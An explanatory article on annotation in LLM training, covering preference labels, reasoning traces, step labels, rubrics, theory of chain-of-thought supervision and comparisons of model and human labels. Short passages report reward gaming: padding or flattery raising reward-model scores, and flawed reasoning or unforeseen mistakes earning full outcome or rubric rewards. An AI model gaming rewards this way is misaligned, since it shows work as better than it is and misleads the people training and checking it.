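# Model-assisted labelling and expert-written reasoning in the training of large language models

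## What human annotators do in training a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Companies train these models in several stages, most of which need material that people prepare specifically for training. An annotator is a person paid to label, compare, correct or write that material. Expert annotators do the same work in subjects they know professionally or academically.

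Human annotation used to consist mainly of ordinary annotators producing large numbers of labels and answers. Many of the routine labels now come from model-assisted labelling, in which a model proposes or assigns labels and people handle only some of the cases. Companies meanwhile pay people for harder tasks, such as writing out how they reason through a problem.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Annotators contribute little at this stage because people wrote the text for other reasons. The resulting base model continues a text rather than answering it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, makes this distinction at the outset. Given an arithmetic question, a base model may well produce the next question on the worksheet. The later stages, which turn this predictor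 into something useful, are called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Annotators write instructions and good responses to them, and the model learns to reproduce the responses token by token. For an instruction x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃, …, training increases the sum log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …, where p is the probability the model assigns to a token given everything before it. Each token has the same weight in the sum, so a "therefore" in the middle counts as much as the number at the end. The responses can also come from another model, usually a stronger one, which is called distillation. According to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, early post-training relied heavily on carefully written human answers, while people now put much of their effort into writing prompts and into tasks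 at the edge of what models can do.

The next stage uses preference labels, which are judgements of which of two answers is better. The model writes both answers and an annotator compares them, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers may then reduce the rating to a plain choice. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score new answers. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score, so a lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Another method, direct preference optimization, takes less compute and trains the language model directly on the pairs. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that this method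 needs no separate reward model.

Preference labels go out of date quickly. Lambert notes that they work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a team that has improved its model has reason to collect new labels. The reward model is also imperfect, and padding or flattery can raise an answer's score.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned judge with a program. The model attempts a problem many times, the program compares each final answer with a reference answer (or runs tests, if the task is to write code), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls this the method of choice for bringing out reasoning in language models. People supply the problems, reference answers and tests, but they do not have to write out any reasoning, and some developers have trained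 models this way without human-written traces.

### One problem in six forms

A small example is counting the positive integers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. The 6 multiples of 15 are in both groups and must be subtracted from each, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 2 × 6 = 40.

An annotator could supply only the answer, "40". A program can then check any number of attempts against it with no further human work, but it cannot check the reasoning behind them. Suppose an attempt wrongly counts zero as a positive integer and so gets 34 multiples of 3, 20 of 5 and 7 of 15. Each count is one too high, but the errors cancel, so 34 + 20 − 2 × 7 is also 40 and the program rewards the attempt. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives this as a reason to check the steps as well, since rewarding the outcome can encourage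 bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

For a preference label, the annotator compares two attempts. One adds the groups and gets 52, and the other subtracts the overlap once and gets 46. The annotator prefers 46 because that attempt at least dealt with the overlap. Both are wrong, but Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers fail. Unlike a bare answer, a preference label can therefore rank wrong answers, or rank two correct ones by clarity. But the label doesn't include the reason for the choice, so the reward model has to learn from many pairs whether annotators were rewarding correctness, length or tidy formatting.

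A written solution is the tidy explanation that a textbook would print:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100 and 19 multiples of 5. The 6 multiples of 15 belong to both groups, and the question excludes them, so we subtract them from each. The answer is 33 + 19 − 2 × 6 = 40.

This gives the model a method it could reuse with 4 and 7 in place of 3 and 5. It leaves out how anyone would find the method, or notice having got it wrong. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, includes that part:

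> 99 is 3 × 33, so there are 33 multiples of 3. 100 is 5 × 20, so there are 20 multiples of 5. No, the numbers must be below 100, so there are 19. That makes 52, but it counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so I subtract 6 and get 46. I'll check the method on a smaller case. Below 16 I want 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, which is six numbers. My method gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. It still counts 15, which should be excluded. So I need to subtract the overlap twice, which gives 52 − 12 = 40.

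The trace shows a doubt, a test on a smaller case and a correction. It also contains the false statement that the answer is 46, which supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce along with the rest.

People do not naturally write out their reasoning the way a reasoning model does. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former competition solvers to document their thinking in great detail on 50 mathematics problems, and told them not to copy the style of reasoning models. The researchers observed that people usually write a solution after solving the problem informally, and tend to put the conclusion before the steps that support it. A model might derive that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. A human writer already knows that the triangle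 is equilateral and tends to state it first.

Step labels are judgements of somebody else's reasoning, one line at a time. Here an annotator has marked a model's attempt:

| Step in the model's attempt | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100. | positive |
| 2. There are 19 multiples of 5 below 100. | positive |
| 3. There are 6 multiples of 15 below 100. | positive |
| 4. So the count is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. | negative |
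| 5. The answer is 46. | (no label) |

The three-way scheme comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), whose annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions. Their instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and every other step was negative. For example, the line "3 × 33 = 99", placed after step 1, would be neutral. Annotators knew the final answer but were not shown a reference solution, so that they would not favour one path.

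Labelling stopped at the first negative step. This is sensible because later steps can be ambiguous: step 5 follows correctly from step 4 but is false, so it could be labelled either way. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by reducing the record to the position of the first wrong step, which here is 4. A reward model trained on step labels (a process reward model) estimates the chance that each step is correct, and Lightman and colleagues multiplied these chances to score a whole solution. If the chances for the first four steps were 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.05, the score after step 4 would be about 0.05.

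Labels on each step show where the error is, which neither a bare answer nor a preference label does. These labels are expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to automate them. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* describes a method in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and researchers count how often it reaches the right answer. In the example, many attempts from step 3 should reach 40, but few from step 4 would. The drawback is that the labels then depend on the tendencies of the model that finished the solutions.

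The last form is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer, often with weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall. For the divisibility problem an annotator might write:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Essential: gives 40 as the final answer | 5 |
| Important: removes the multiples of 15 from both groups | 3 |
| Optional: takes no more than five lines | 1 |
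| Pitfall: includes multiples of 15 in the final count | −1 |

A model then judges whether each criterion holds. Under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and the absolute weight of each negative one it avoids. The total is divided by the sum of all the absolute weights, which is 10 here. A bare "40" scores 0.7, and the attempt that ended in 46 scores 0.1 if it kept to five lines. The attempt that counted zero scores 1.0 because the rubric's author did not foresee that mistake.

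A rubric specifies what matters in an answer and how much, which a reward model must otherwise infer from preference labels. Rubrics also work where no program can check the result, as with a medical explanation or a legal memo. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, covers both this use and rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics that a check of the final answer would miss. Some rubrics are written by experts and others are drafted by models. *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, includes a prompt that asks a language model for a rubric, given the question and a reference answer.

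The skill and time involved vary a good deal. The times below are rough estimates for this one easy problem, not measurements.

| Form | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Solving the problem | 1–2 minutes |
| Preference label | Telling a better attempt from a worse one | Under a minute |
| Written solution | Solving it and explaining it clearly | About 5 minutes |
| Reasoning trace | Solving it while recording thoughts that usually go unwritten | 10 minutes or more |
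| Step labels | Following someone else's method and finding its first error | 1–3 minutes per attempt |
| Rubric | Predicting how answers will go wrong and weighing the faults | About 10 minutes, once for all attempts |

Harder problems take more money, time and skill to annotate. Du and colleagues, who used problems up to the level of the US mathematical olympiad, describe human-written reasoning as expensive and time-consuming. Labelling also requires skill. Lightman and colleagues admitted annotators to the main phase of their project only if they agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

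### Mechanical cases and judgement cases

Checking whether an attempt ends in 40 is a mechanical case, because everyone who correctly applies the stated rule gives the same label. Deciding which of two correct explanations a fifteen-year-old would find clearer is a judgement case, where competent people may disagree without anyone having made a mistake.

Mechanical cases can still be hard. The rules of algebra determine which line of a long proof is the first invalid one, but finding it may take a mathematician. One item can also require both mechanical checks and judgement. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the letters, and developers can build preference pairs from that check without asking anyone, but choosing the better of two such poems is a matter of taste. Labelling the steps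 of a solution can also involve both. Lightman and colleagues let annotators use "neutral" for steps that were technically valid but subtly misleading, which postponed the decision about how to treat them.

Whether a case is mechanical to label depends partly on what the people in charge have decided. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply one belief set down in the guidelines, from descriptive labelling, which records the annotators' own differing beliefs. Hate speech is a standard example, because any two annotators may read the same post differently depending on their backgrounds and experiences (*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, 2023). Somebody building a moderation system can make many posts mechanical to label by writing a rule, for instance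 that a slur counts as hateful even when the speaker belongs to the group it targets. People may still disagree about the rule, but the people who wrote the guidelines have already decided what annotators should apply.

Most labelling projects do not record which guidelines annotators used for each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators report these guidelines with the label. This would help identify items that require judgement. If annotators cite no guideline for an item, or cite conflicting ones, it is probably such a case.

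A model can take over mechanical cases sooner than judgement cases mainly because mistakes on mechanical cases are easy to find. Developers can put the rule into a program or the model's instructions, and anyone who doubts a label can apply the rule again. Judgement cases cannot be checked this way. If seven out of ten annotators call a post hateful, a model that always outputs "hateful" matches the majority but loses the other three opinions, which may have been the reason for asking ten people. *Large Language Models* lists a related problem with human labels, the narrow population of labellers, among the limitations of training on human preferences.

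### Two claims

The present division of labour rests partly on the claim that models can do the routine labelling without loss. Whether this is true depends largely on which cases count as routine, and on whether "loss" means disagreement with human labels or a worse model at the end of training.

The other claim is that experts' written-out thinking teaches a model to reason better than their answers alone do. The trace above contains much more than the answer, but supervised fine-tuning makes the model copy someone else's steps, including the detour through 46, whereas reinforcement learning that checks only for "40" leaves the model to find its own. A longer text also doesn't necessarily teach the model more, particularly if the model would have been very unlikely to write it.

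## What learning theory says about steps and final answers

Learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies how many examples and how much computation a learner needs. It partly supports the claim that learners gain more from written-out steps than from final answers. On some tasks, a learner that sees the steps succeeds quickly, while one that sees only answers would have to search for impractically long. The proofs rest on assumptions that experts' texts often don't meet.

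### The parity example

Suppose a hidden rule uses 10 of the positions in a 20-bit string. The answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find out which of the 184,756 possible sets of 10 positions the rule uses.

A learner that sees only the strings and their answers cannot improve gradually, because a guess with nine of the ten positions right agrees with the true answer on exactly half of all strings, the same as a guess with none right. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, relies on many small adjustments that each reduce the error a little, but no small adjustment reduces the error here.

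If each example also includes the running parity, the first step gives the parity of two of the hidden positions, each later step adds one more position, and the ninth step gives the answer. The learner has 190 possible pairs to search for the first step. Once it has found the pair, it has 18 remaining positions to search for the second step, 17 for the third, and so on. The whole search covers 190 + 18 + 17 + … + 11 = 306 candidates.

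The steps reduce the number of candidates by a factor of 600, but the number of examples needed by only about a third. Each random string rules out a given wrong candidate with probability one half, so after 25 answers the chance that any wrong subset remains is at most 184,755 / 2²⁵, or about 0.6%. With the running parity, 16 examples give a similar guarantee. For 32 bits and 16 hidden positions, the learner must search 601,080,390 subsets without the steps and 825 candidates with them.

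Parity is hard for learners that use gradient descent and similar methods, but not for every method. Somebody who knew that the answers were parities could treat each example as a linear equation modulo 2 and solve a few dozen of them by elimination. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied a version in which the steps form a tree, with parities of pairs of bits, then of pairs of pairs. They proved that a simple recurrent network can learn the task from these steps in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Without the steps, its error stays near 50% unless the number of updates is exponential in the number of bits. This negative result covers only full gradient descent. Variants that use random samples of the data can learn parities from a specially constructed starting point.

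They also trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. At 32 bits, a network trained without the steps had learned nothing after more than two million updates, but the same network learned the task easily when trained with the steps.

### Examples and computation

The same paper extends the result from parity to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided that the trace records the output of every elementary logical operation. Wies and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions about the security of encryption, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from inputs and outputs alone, whatever the method. A learner that could work out every such function this way could learn to decrypt messages without the key.

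Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even a linear next-token predictor can learn any efficiently computable function, given a suitable set of step-by-step traces for that function. The theorem uses a separate predictor for each position in the trace. For the error on whole traces of T steps to be at most ε, each predictor must have error at most ε/T, so longer traces require more examples.

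A language model uses the same network for every token. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) model this by assuming that one fixed, deterministic rule produces each token from the text so far. The rule belongs to a class the learner knows, and the token after T steps is the answer. They measure the size of the class by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Ignoring smaller factors, a learner that sees only answers may need about dT/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε, and for some classes it cannot do better. With full traces, about (d log T)/ε examples are enough.

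The larger difference is in computation. A trace of T tokens splits into T ordinary examples, each pairing the text so far with the next token, so a learner that can efficiently fit single steps can also efficiently fit whole traces. A learner without the traces also has to guess the missing tokens. Joshi and colleagues showed that learning without traces can be intractable even when each token comes from a simple weighted vote of the preceding bits, assuming again that certain cryptographic problems are hard. They do not know whether traces also reduce the number of examples needed when tokens are generated by such votes.

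Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining log T. They showed that for any class of finite VC dimension, the number of full traces needed does not depend on their length. With only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow with trace length at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. The number of examples saved by including the steps therefore varies by task.

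Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, calculate this saving for a given task. Consider every rule that gets more than a fraction ε of the answers wrong. For each one, take the probability that its trace and answer both match the true ones on a random problem. The "CoT information" I(ε) is minus the logarithm of the largest of these probabilities. For a finite class H, the number of traces

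m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

is enough to bring the error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The standard formula for answers alone has ε in place of I(ε). Suppose that every rule with more than one wrong answer in a thousand also gives a different trace on at least half of all problems. I(ε) is then at least log 2, or 0.69, and one trace is worth nearly 700 answers.

In one simulation, the rule was a small machine that moves between states as it reads ten symbols, and the trace listed those states. The theory predicted that traces would cut the number of examples needed about 600-fold, and the measured reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. For a repeated weighted vote, the theory predicted a sixfold reduction, and the simulation gave about fivefold. For the parity task, I(ε) is no larger with the trace than without it, so the benefit of steps is mainly computational.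 A rule that is wrong only about the last of the ten positions gives the same first eight steps as the true rule and a different answer half the time, so the trace is no better than the answer alone at excluding it.

### Missing, noisy and mixed steps

These theorems assume that the trace includes every step and that each step is simple to learn. Experts skip steps that seem obvious to them. In the parity example, the cost of skipping is easy to calculate:

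| What the trace shows | Candidates to search |
|---|---|
| The parity after every added position | 306 |
| The parity after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 positions | 620 |
| The parity after 5 and 10 positions | 18,507 |
| The answer only | 184,756 |

Leaving out every other step only doubles the search, but giving a single halfway result saves much less of it than the full trace does. Malach proved a general version for parities, in which merging k steps into one shortens the trace by a factor of about k, while the computation that gradient-type learners need grows exponentially with k. A skipped step therefore matters little if the student can already do it, as a pretrained model often can, but matters a lot if the student would have to discover it. The theorems mostly describe students that start with no relevant knowledge.

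The general case of missing steps remains an open problem. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, by Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), proposes studying when learning stays easy if a random process has erased some tokens from the traces. For noisy steps, Altabaa and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed. The bound rises as the noise hides more of the differences between rules, but it does not guarantee that any particular number of noisy traces is enough.

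They also found a case in which correct steps do harm. It arises when some rule available to the student gives all the right answers but none can reproduce the steps. Every rule may then fit the traces equally badly, in which case choosing the best fit gives no guarantee, and the student would do better to ignore the steps and learn from the answers.

Correct traces from different people can also conflict. One expert might add the hidden positions from left to right and another from right to left. Joshi, Magen and colleagues proved that learning from two sources that cover different kinds of problem can be cryptographically hard, even if the learner knows who wrote each trace and could easily learn from either source alone. Learning from an unsorted mixture of several sources can be equally hard, although a small subset from one of them would be enough. They acknowledge that people often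 criticise worst-case results like these for overstating practical difficulty. Still, the results give a reason to edit traces into one style, even if every trace is correct.

Training data can also be incomplete because only some examples have steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find the parity of 50-bit strings. Some examples gave the running parity, and the rest gave only the answer. When a quarter of the examples had steps, the model's most likely output after millions of examples was still a guess without steps, which was right half the time.

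The threshold was about one third because of how the two kinds of example begin. A full trace starts with the first bit of the string, and a bare answer equals that bit half the time. If a fraction c of the examples have steps, the odds of continuing rather than stopping after that bit are c to (1 − c)/2, so stopping is more likely when c is below 1/3.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then raised accuracy to 100% within a small number of updates. The model already produced full traces some of the time, which earned the reward more often than guesses did. This is how training on answers alone can work despite the hardness theorems. Tsilivis and colleagues also proved, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning succeeds if traces are not exponentially rare in the earlier training data. But the proof assumes a reward that checks the whole trace, so the evidence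 for rewards based on the final answer alone is experimental.

### Text that the model would not have written

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the training text, where p is again the probability that the model gives to each token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss on a text is therefore higher when the model gives the text a lower probability.

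The average loss of a model p on texts from a source q, such as a group of experts, is H(q) + KL(q‖p). The entropy H(q) reflects how varied the experts' writing is, and training the model cannot reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is zero only if the model gives every text the same probability as the source does. On text the model writes itself, the average loss is the model's entropy, H(p). The distribution gap is the difference between the two averages, H(q) + KL(q‖p) − H(p).

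A large gap can come from a useful idea that the model lacks or merely from an expert's unusual turn of phrase. The model may give both a probability of 0.01, and the loss is then the same for both. This may be one reason why human-written traces have often been less useful than model-written ones in training experiments.

The loss also doesn't measure how well the model continues from its own text, mistakes included, as it must after training. During training, the model predicts each token after a correct beginning that the expert wrote. Wies and colleagues proved that the error on the final answer is at most the sum of the errors on the individual steps, each measured after a correct beginning. This bound guarantees a low final error only if the individual errors are tiny. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole trace right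 only 37% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it needs an error rate of about 0.05% per step.

The bound treats every step after the first mistake as wrong, because the training data may contain nothing about what to do next. An expert's polished solution never contains a false intermediate result, so it cannot show how to recover from one. Suppose the chance of a first mistake is e at each step. If the model recovers at once, it makes about eT wrong steps on average in a trace of T steps. If it never recovers, a mistake at step t makes all the steps from t onwards wrong, and the average rises to about eT²/2. For e = 0.1% and T = 100, the model makes about 0.1 wrong steps if it recovers at once and 5 if it never does. A trace that includes a mistake and its correction gives the model some practice in recovering. Reinforcement learning gives it more, since the model trains on its own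 attempts.

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. The task was to fit a linear formula to data, and the teacher's trace was a series of successively better estimates. The student learned to predict each estimate from the teacher's previous one, then had to continue from its own estimates for more steps than the teacher had shown. With enough data, it recovered the teacher's method exactly and could continue indefinitely. Otherwise, its error could stay bounded or grow without limit. The squared error grew with the square of the number of steps if mistakes merely accumulated, and exponentially if each step magnified earlier mistakes. When each problem came with few data points, adding more of the teacher's steps to the training data made long runs worse at first, and they became stable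 only when still more steps were added.

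## How closely model labels match human and expert labels

The simplest way to test whether models can do routine labelling is to have a model and people label the same items. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) did this in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, using 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate posts. Research assistants, crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) and GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, followed the same written instructions. They decided, for example, whether a text was relevant to the topic and whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution.

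On average, the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, at a thirtieth of the price. Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the research assistants, and counted only texts that two assistants had labelled the same way, which left out many of the hard ones. Even on the remaining texts, the model's accuracy on relevance ranged from 59% to 83% across the four sets. Two runs of the model at the default setting gave the same label 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two assistants and 56% for two crowd workers, but the model may have made the same mistakes in both runs.

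### Agreement and chance

Percentages also flatter annotators when one label is rare. Suppose that a person and a model each mark 10 of 100 messages as threats:

| | Model: threat | Model: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: threat | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Person: no threat | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 messages, but a program that never marked anything as a threat would also agree with the person on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p₀ with the agreement pₑ that the two would reach if they handed out labels at random, each at their usual rate:

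κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the example, pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The program that never marks a threat gets a kappa of 0. If each had marked half the messages as threats and still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of annotators. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

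In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three people label texts for several political-science studies. Pairs of them agreed on 90% of texts in one task and 88% in another. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.37 in the first task and 0.73 in the second because the label was much rarer in the first.

A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. If three annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. A model that was always right would agree with the majority on only 89.6% of items, while a model that always matched the majority would score 100% and be wrong on 10.4% of items.

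Annotators' mistakes are often not independent, which makes the majority label less reliable. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) asked students to label opinions in restaurant reviews. Two of the students misread the guidelines in the same way and marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. If two such annotators are on a panel of three, their mistake becomes the majority label.

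### Easy, subjective and specialist tasks

Nakamura and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison. They took 14 labelling tasks from published studies, with 100 texts for each, and gave the same instructions to 13 models and three PhD students (themselves). On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement with one another (alpha) averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts per task, agreed with the students less than the models did.

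Models also matched people less often on texts that people disagreed about. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched one student on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed, but on only 66% where they disagreed. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached almost the same level. Some apparent model error therefore comes from vague instructions. But the students had no training on the tasks and could not discuss hard cases, so matching them is a lower standard than matching a trained team.

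How people compare with models depends on how precise the label has to be. In the restaurant study, the easier task was to say which topics a German sentence judged, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive. The harder one was to mark the exact words as well. Agreement within each group, on a scale where 100% means identical labels, was as follows:

| Group | Easier task | Harder task |
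|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79% | 32% |
| Students | 63% | 51% |
| Two experts | 87% | 72% |
| Five runs of one model | 97% | 90% |

The experts discussed their disagreements after each batch and labelled a different set of sentences from the other groups. The model was consistent, but its labels were only about as useful as the students' for training other models. The savings depended on the model used. Donhauser and colleagues paid crowd workers about £0.41 per sentence for three sets of labels. They estimated that a small model on their own hardware would cost at most $0.0025 per sentence, and an expensive commercial one about $0.36.

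On subjective tasks, a model can outperform beginners without producing good labels. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which studied how writers express evaluations, found that a model was more accurate than linguists in training and nearly as accurate as a senior researcher. However, overall agreement was too low to use either the human or the model labels to train a classifier.

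Evidence on specialist work is mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found a notable gap between models and experts in finance, law and biomedicine. Experts also sometimes disagree with one another. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three people with legal training judged whether technical documents complied with the European Union's AI Act, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.65, so a model that disagrees with one of them may agree with another.

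### When a model may stand in for an annotator

Annotators disagree among themselves, so it is fairer to ask whether a model's labels match those of a group of annotators as closely as another annotator's would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a statistical test for this, which needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

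The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares, for each item, how well the model and that annotator agree with the others. If the model and the other annotators label an item "yes" but the omitted annotator labels it "no", only the model gets credit. If the model and the omitted annotator agree equally well with the others, both get credit. The model beats that annotator if its share of credited items is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance ε. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple tests.

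The allowance reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, so the test is more lenient when the model would replace an expert. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of their six models passed with some form of prompt. Within one dataset of skin lesion images, the models passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The researchers also proved that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority label, so the test can't identify a model that is right when most people are wrong.

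Many datasets, including collections of preference labels, have different annotators for different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such datasets. It draws three human labels for each item, calculates alpha, replaces one of the three with the model's label and calculates alpha again. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of several hundred random resamples.

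Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, passed on 16 of 20 datasets. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. People had an alpha of 0.90 on that dataset, and replacing one of them with a model lowered it to 0.61 or less. The loneliness dataset is an exception to the pattern Nakamura and colleagues found, in which models did better where people agreed more.

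Omar and colleagues had reference labels for one set of photographs, so they could compare test results with accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is less informative when people barely agree, because even random labels can pass if human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is above 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that. In simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, a model that followed only the larger group often passed.

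In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) applied the original test to specialist grading, using 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, scored on 103 criteria. The best combination of model and prompt passed on 90 criteria. But they tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models. With so many attempts, some will pass by luck, so researchers need to check the winners on new answers.

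### Labels that change a conclusion

Agreement measures treat all mistakes alike, but mistakes that lean in one direction usually do more damage. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of whether a drug causes a side effect, with 10,000 patient records and a true effect of 1.0:

| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | 85.0% | 0.62 |
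| Misses side effects mainly in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects mainly in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate labellers gave the worse estimates, and in opposite directions.

The same can happen with real data. In a trial of a reading programme in 30 American schools, human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44 on pupils' writing. When Yang and Wang had eight models grade the same essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some models reproduced the finding that broadcasts tend to credit officials for good economic news, while labels from others suggested that broadcasts tend to blame officials for bad economic news. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) notes that models are biased in different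 directions, so a researcher who changes models midway could reverse a result without changing the analysis.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions. The name is a play on p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. In LLM hacking they vary the model or the prompt instead, perhaps without meaning any harm. The team repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models, and half were wrong with the smallest. A dishonest researcher could produce a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses that had no true effect by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt.

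The risk was highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where nearly 70% of conclusions differed from those that human labels supported. Some of those human labels may themselves have been mistaken. The risk did not correlate with how well human annotators agreed, so tasks that seemed mechanical were no safer. A training set isn't used to test a hypothesis, but a model trained on labels biased in one direction may learn the same bias.

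### Sending some cases to people

Projects rarely have to choose between using only a model and using only people. A common arrangement has three steps:

1. The model labels every item and gives each label a confidence score.
2. The project keeps the most confident labels and sends the other items to people, preferably without showing them the model's label, which might sway them.
3. People also label a random sample of the items that the project kept, to estimate how many of those labels are wrong.

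Suppose a project has 10,000 items and keeps the model's labels for 8,000 of them, of which 3% are wrong. People label the other 2,000 and get 8% wrong, because these items are harder. That makes 240 + 160 = 400 wrong labels, or 4% overall. If the model had labelled everything and got 25% of the hard items wrong, there would have been 740 wrong labels, or 7.4%.

The audit in step 3 tests whether the 3% error rate is realistic. If it is, people should find about 12 errors in a random sample of 400 kept items. If they find exactly 12, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 5.2%. If the project investigates whenever people find 19 or more errors, it will investigate less than 4% of the time when the true rate is 3%, only about a quarter of the time when it is 4%, and about 88% of the time when it is 6%.

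The audit also often misses rare faults. If the model mislabels all eight items of some unusual kind, the sample will include none of them about two-thirds of the time. Auditors make mistakes too, so someone should check each mismatch before counting it as the model's error.

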